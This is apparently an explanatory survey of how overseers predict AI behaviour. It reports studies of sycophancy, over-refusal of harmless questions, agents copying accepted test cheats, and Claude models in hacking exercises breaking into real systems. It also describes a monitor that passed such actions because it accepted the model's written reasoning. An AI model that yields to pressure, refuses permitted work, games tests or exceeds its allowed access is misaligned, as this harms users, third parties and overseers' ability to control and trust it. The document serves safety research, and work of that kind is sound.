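Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed the behavior through 741 checkpoints of 30 models, including 504 from pretraining. They presented 240 short moral accounts, such as one by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then gave an opposing opinion, questioned the answer or made a neutral remark. Their measure of yielding is

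yielding = rate of changed verdicts after an opposing opinion − rate after a neutral remark

At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict 46 percent of the time after the neutral remark, a control that applied no pressure. This suggests that some of the high scores for pretrained models in the study by Yang and colleagues may reflect unstable answers, since that test counts every correct answer a model abandons after a rebuttal.

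Even with this control, most of the models yielded before SFT or preference training. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon yielded from its first available checkpoint. Across 29 models, yielding typically changed by 0.11, up or down, between the end of pretraining and the final release.

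But which questions a model yielded on depended mostly on training after the pretraining stage. Huang and Cai used each checkpoint to predict the questions on which pressure would move the final model most. They first predicted as well as they could from the checkpoint's answers without pressure, then measured what share of the remaining error disappeared when they added its answers under pressure. For pretrained models, the median reduction in error was only 3 percent. After SFT, the reduction was typically between 39 and 89 percent in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, and after DPO mostly between 78 and 97 percent.

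Models built on the same pretrained model could therefore have quite different weaknesses. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both started from Llama 3.1 8B, but in the peanut case an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3 and only from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's assistant.

Both studies found that a model can be sycophantic before preference training, and that preference training doesn't consistently increase average sycophancy. This is good evidence that preference training isn't the sole or usual origin of sycophancy. But Huang and Cai's results also show that it can change which questions a model yields on without changing the average, so a developer who compared only average scores could miss a large effect.

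### What checkpoints can't show

A checkpoint comparison shows when a behavior changed, but checkpoints can differ in several ways. The data, the training method and the amount of training all differ between SFT and DPO, and Huang and Cai note that they can't isolate which is responsible. Most models also have only one public training run, so there is no way to measure how much the result would vary with a different seed.

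When a behavior appears early in training, fixing that stage may not be enough to remove it. If developers removed sycophantic replies from the SFT data, preference training might bring the behavior back. A behavior that first appears after SFT may also come from pretraining. A pretrained model often fails to answer as an assistant, so SFT may only make an existing habit visible, as in Rosser and Lee's explanation of the habits that appeared after training on code.

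Other models can also influence a training stage. Much of the SFT data in the study by Yang and colleagues came from advanced models that had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned sycophancy from human preferences, their replies could pass it on, and the sycophancy would then seem to come from SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

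Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting several training runs from the same checkpoint and changing one thing at a time. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) does this with OLMo 3 7B, which became more sycophantic during DPO. Training the SFT model to imitate only the chosen replies produced less than half of that increase, while six methods that used both chosen and rejected replies each produced at least as much sycophancy as the original DPO training. The model seems to learn sycophancy from the contrast between the replies, even when the chosen ones aren't openly sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 training examples identified by a probe had only a weak effect, so knowing the stage and kind of training wasn't enough to find a set of examples that a developer could delete to fix the problem.

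## Which predictions about new cases an overseer can rely on

An overseer is anyone who decides how to audit a model, whether to release it, how to monitor it or what to train it on next. These decisions depend on predicting what the model will do in cases nobody has seen. A retraining test can confirm where a behavior came from, but only for the prompts in the test, and the cases that worry an overseer most are often unlike those prompts.

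### Six kinds of new case

Suppose tests have confirmed that an assistant refuses more than half of all harmless questions containing the word "lethal". An overseer might want to extend this finding to:

- new questions of the same kind
- other topics or wording, such as "fatal" or a question in French
- a new setting, such as a team of agents that read one another's work
- another company's assistant
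- the same assistant after more training
- an assistant that suspects someone is testing it

An overseer can predict refusals on new questions of the same kind with little difficulty. The pattern is reliable there because it was tested on held-out questions, even if clustering first suggested it. The overseer can also use an internal direction to predict, before the assistant replies, whether it will refuse a particular question. Influence functions add little here, since a ranking of training examples doesn't show which new questions will lead to refusals.

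New topics and wording are riskier, because an explanation can fit all the familiar cases for the wrong reason. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "doctor". Suppose all the doctors in the available data are men and all the men are doctors, and a certain neuron makes the model write the masculine *el*. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, which would not. The available data can't show which, but a sentence about a male nurse could. Clustering can show which topics the familiar cases leave out. Influence functions can suggest topics to test, because they sometimes link a behavior to training data on a different topic, as in emergent misalignment.

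A new setting raises a more basic problem. If every transcript comes from an agent working alone, no analysis of those transcripts, whether it uses clusters, directions or influence scores, can measure how the agent responds to teammates.

A pattern found in one model's transcripts is only a hypothesis about another model, although a developer can easily test it on the other model's replies. Researchers have to recompute feature directions for each model, because each network has its own activation space. Influence scores transfer only partly between models.

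More training can also change when a behavior occurs without changing its average rate, as when preference training changes which questions a model gives in on. An overseer can use the faster direction-based scores to screen new data before training, but must retrain the model to find out whether the screening worked.

Predictions are hardest to check when a model suspects it is being tested, because any prompt a researcher writes is a test. Clustering can pick out transcripts in which the model writes down its suspicion. A feature for being tested might detect suspicion that the model doesn't write down, and influence functions could in principle identify the training data that taught the model to recognize tests. But researchers also need to know what the model does when it believes the situation is real. Ordinary conversations provide some evidence, though they rarely include the dangerous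 situations that concern researchers.

The methods also differ in what they require and how they usually fail:

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it can establish | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, then a test on new prompts | Transcripts and the ability to query the model | About $49 to group 100,000 conversations, plus the test | A rate for prompts like the tested ones | Misses conditions that the transcripts don't contain |
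| Feature analysis, then steering or ablation | The model's activations | A few dozen labeled prompts for a direction, far more data for an SAE | That a direction predicts or controls the behavior in one model | The direction tracks something that merely coincided with the behavior |
| Influence functions, then retraining | Weights, training data and the means to retrain | About 33 hours to score 100,000 examples, plus training runs | That changing certain data changes the behavior in one model | The remaining data teaches the same behavior |

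### Predicting new behavior from a model's internals

Researchers have only begun to test whether internal features found on familiar data predict behavior on unfamiliar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "((()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". The training data contained no strings on which the two rules disagree.

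All the networks classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, some followed the counting rule and others tended to follow the nesting rule. Another 18 accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They didn't use this shortcut on familiar strings, so their accuracy on those strings did not reveal it.

The researchers then used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. The nesting rule needs this information. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

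The internal evidence from the head helped most with networks unlike those already studied. On networks that the researchers had held back, predictions from the head had an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while predictions from the network's size and training settings had an AUC of 0.95. For combinations of settings that were not in the sample, predictions from the settings fell to 0.54, and predictions from the head fell to 0.73.

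The head could predict the behavior without causing it. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one version of the head followed the nesting rule less, while networks with the other version followed it more. So in the second group, the head had been reducing how much the networks followed the rule, even though it predicted that they would follow it.

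Causes seem to matter more for predicting how one model will handle different questions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price was between two amounts, such as $3 and $8. Earlier research had found that a model can do this by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results.

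Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has carried out these steps on a new question. The researchers first locate the part of the activations that holds an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They copy that part from the new question into the model's runs on k familiar questions that it answered correctly. Each familiar answer should then become whatever the steps require:

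score = runs that give the required answer / k

If 9 of 10 runs do so, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new question is probably right.

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for 8 of the 10 changes the study made to its questions, which included a different currency sign, typing errors, other languages and rephrasing. For questions in dollars, a probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation and 0.79 for the model's own confidence, so an overseer who chose a method by its results on familiar questions would have chosen the probe. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the probe and the confidence score both fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86.

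The method is less useful when researchers know only part of the mechanism. On one instruction-following task, it scored 0.86 when the prompts became longer, compared with 0.93 for the model's confidence. It also takes about k times as much computation. A feature that has a causal effect isn't necessarily predictive. Some early activations strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them even when it goes on to make a mistake.

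The two studies are compatible because one compared networks and the other compared questions. Training that produces the nesting rule may also tend to produce a certain head, which makes the head a useful sign of the rule even if it doesn't help the network. Within one model, there is no reason to expect a feature the model doesn't use to keep tracking correct answers once the questions change. An overseer usually has one model and many possible inputs, so Huang and colleagues' result is more relevant. But it concerns correct answers to well-defined tasks, which are much easier to specify than refusal or misuse.

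*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a harder test, in which entrants predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will still solve it after the problem is changed, for example by giving a triangle new side lengths. Guessing would be right half the time. In early trials on a model with 8 billion weights, a probe was right 58 percent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 percent of the time. These figures varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively between parts of the data, so the probe may be little better than guessing.

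### From one agent to a group

A rate measured on agents working alone can be a very poor guide to what they do in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and let the agent stop and report the problem instead. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone, but 94 percent of agents cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. An overseer who relied on the first rate would expect about one cheater in a team of 16, when there would be about 15 if all of them had seen an accepted cheat.

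Some of the difference came from the team instructions rather than from teammates. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that a submission would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated without it. A reviewer who only compared solo transcripts with team transcripts could have attributed the sentence's effect to the group.

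Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68 percent of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96 percent when the acceptance stood. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats went on to cheat.

Cheating may spread because the "accepted" label works as permission, or because the record supplies working code for a test that honest code can't pass. Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B give the first explanation some support. Vaid found a direction for statements that cheating was allowed and scaled it so that an agent working alone scored 0 and an agent with explicit permission scored 1. Agents that saw an accepted cheat averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels averaged 0.35, but the margins of error overlap.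 Stricter acceptance tests should stop most of the spread if the label is the main cause, but if the code alone is enough, developers would also have to remove rejected cheats from the record, which nobody tried in these experiments.

Even a rate measured in one group may not hold in another. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. On one problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

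Cheating has also spread where researchers did not plant it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes agents working on mathematical proofs. Fraudulent proofs entered a shared library of accepted work, where other agents found and reused them. Influence is harder to measure in cases like this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents that found cheats on a shared message board may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments largely avoid this problem because their design determined which agents saw a cheat.

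### Explaining a handful of real incidents

After a real incident, an overseer may have only a few transcripts to explain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a fuller explanation, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret piece of information in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet.

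In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model attacked other systems on its target's network after the target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after accidentally making its target unreachable.

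Anthropic attributes the incidents to two tendencies: interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on (biased reasoning) and continuing a task even when this could cause harm (recklessness).

This explanation replaced a simpler one from July, when Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as they often wrote in their reasoning. If so, evidence that a system was real should have stopped them. To test this, the researchers edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, and had the model continue from there many times. Adding such evidence raised the share of continuations that acknowledged the system might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share that acted outside the permitted environment stayed at about 45 percent. The model abandoned its original route only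 when the transcript included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of the continuations.

The evidence for biased reasoning is less clear. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result by itself, they judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only 1 percent of its actions. But the copies did not see the preceding context, which included the statement that there was no internet access, so some of the gap may come from the model trusting that statement. A fairer comparison would give the copies the same statement but no task to finish.

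A finding about reminders is probably more useful to developers. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic reports the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

However, the models justified their actions in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission to act. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. The model acted against the company in 67 percent of continuations, compared with 69 percent before. A banner forbidding access lowered this to 23 percent. A false belief about being in a simulation therefore can't explain the whole class. In all the incidents, the model persisted with a task that it couldn't complete by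 permitted means.

Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. For 19 percent of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description indicated that the surroundings were real. This could mean the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

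#### What the explanation predicts

The explanation predicts similar behavior when an agent can't finish its task within the rules, has mixed evidence about whether its surroundings are real, and hasn't recently been reminded of its limits. Giving the agent a way to quit should make this behavior less likely. When the researchers told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

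Anthropic tested the main prediction with simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't estimate how often the models would attack real systems, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behavior and, in every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

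A second set of simulations tested whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary coding work. Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 percent, although Sonnet 4.6 had taken severely harmful actions in only 27 percent of the hacking exercises. If both tests measured one general tendency toward recklessness, the models' ranking should have been more similar across the two.

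#### What would refute it

The four incidents consist of only seven runs, all in exercises from one outside company, so an overseer can't use them to reliably estimate how often models break in. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, but it doesn't report how many of those runs put a model in a comparable situation without a break-in, so the overseer also has no contrast set.

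The two tendencies are also broad enough to cover almost any attack. An attack counts as reckless if the model calls the system real, and may count as biased reasoning if the model calls it simulated. More specific predictions would be easier to refute. The case for biased reasoning would be much weaker if copies with the same instructions and evidence, but no task, reached the same conclusions as the original model. The account of persistence would be doubtful if recent reminders and a working way to quit made no difference in a new kind of exercise. If a model hid its actions or pursued a goal of its own, that would need a different explanation.

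Another incident, which the September assessment doesn't cover, could serve as a partly independent test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which it had internet access by design.

### What such explanations can support

In an audit, an explanation is most useful for deciding what to test. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution, and they gave no warning of behavior this serious. Such exercises are now a standard part of its testing. A model that passes them has behaved well under those conditions, but the tests probably still have other gaps.

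A monitor can work without identifying the cause of a behavior, but the cause may affect the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written argument that the system was simulated. When the monitor was given only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. An explanation that attributes the behavior to biased reasoning gives developers a reason to check for this weakness. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would create a different weakness, since the same monitor caught the internal model's incident only because that model wrote down the harm it had caused. Running one monitor with the reasoning and one without it would cover both cases.

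Release decisions require the most from an explanation because they depend on how a model behaves in conditions nobody has tested. Finding a dangerous pattern can justify a delay, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found the released version much more usable. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave certain exercises out of that version's training.

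Those exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The released Mythos 5 had a median biased-reasoning score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, while a version trained with more of these exercises had a median of 2. This is a good reason to add such exercises to the training data, but it doesn't show what caused the biased reasoning. Anthropic looked for a cause and found no single one. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes across five models, and they didn't become more common as training went on. Influence functions might help narrow down which episodes to examine.

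### Whether prediction is enough without a mechanism

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should measure their progress on useful tasks. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had worked on reverse-engineering networks and was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviors that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments and long reasoning. The team now chooses a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, steering the model or using a probe.

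One of the proxy tasks is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. Anthropic did something very similar when it edited transcripts, and the edits revealed more about the incidents than its tools for reading activations did. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives another example from Anthropic, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods for studying a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes simple and boring but effective, and recommended combining several kinds of method.

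Critics of relying on prediction alone worry that it may fail in dangerous situations, which are rare and often unlike the test cases. Two things that always occurred together in the tests may occur separately in those situations, as in the example of the doctor and the Spanish translation. Changing just a currency sign made a probe much less accurate, and an attacker or a model that recognizes tests could cause a much larger change. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that an interpretation must hold on new kinds of data before anyone uses it to evaluate a model. A different objection, made in a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that choosing research by its expected uses could exclude the most important breakthroughs, since nobody could have planned the effects of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries.

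But a mechanism found on familiar data can also fail in new conditions. When Li and colleagues erased their networks' attention patterns, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, while accuracy on new strings often changed substantially. The effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Huang and colleagues had better results with causal features, but mainly on tasks whose mechanism was already clear. Nobody has an equally complete account of the mechanism behind refusal, sycophancy or tool misuse in a large model.

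The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For most monitoring, people can keep comparing predictions with new transcripts and replace a predictor that stops working, so a simple one is good enough if it has passed tests on changed inputs. If a single failure would be irreversible and nobody can test the relevant conditions beforehand, the critics are right that past predictive success is not enough. Current knowledge of mechanisms doesn't solve this problem, so the overseer also needs protections that work even if the prediction is wrong. Anthropic believes that one such protection, isolating the exercises from the internet as intended, would have prevented all four incidents.
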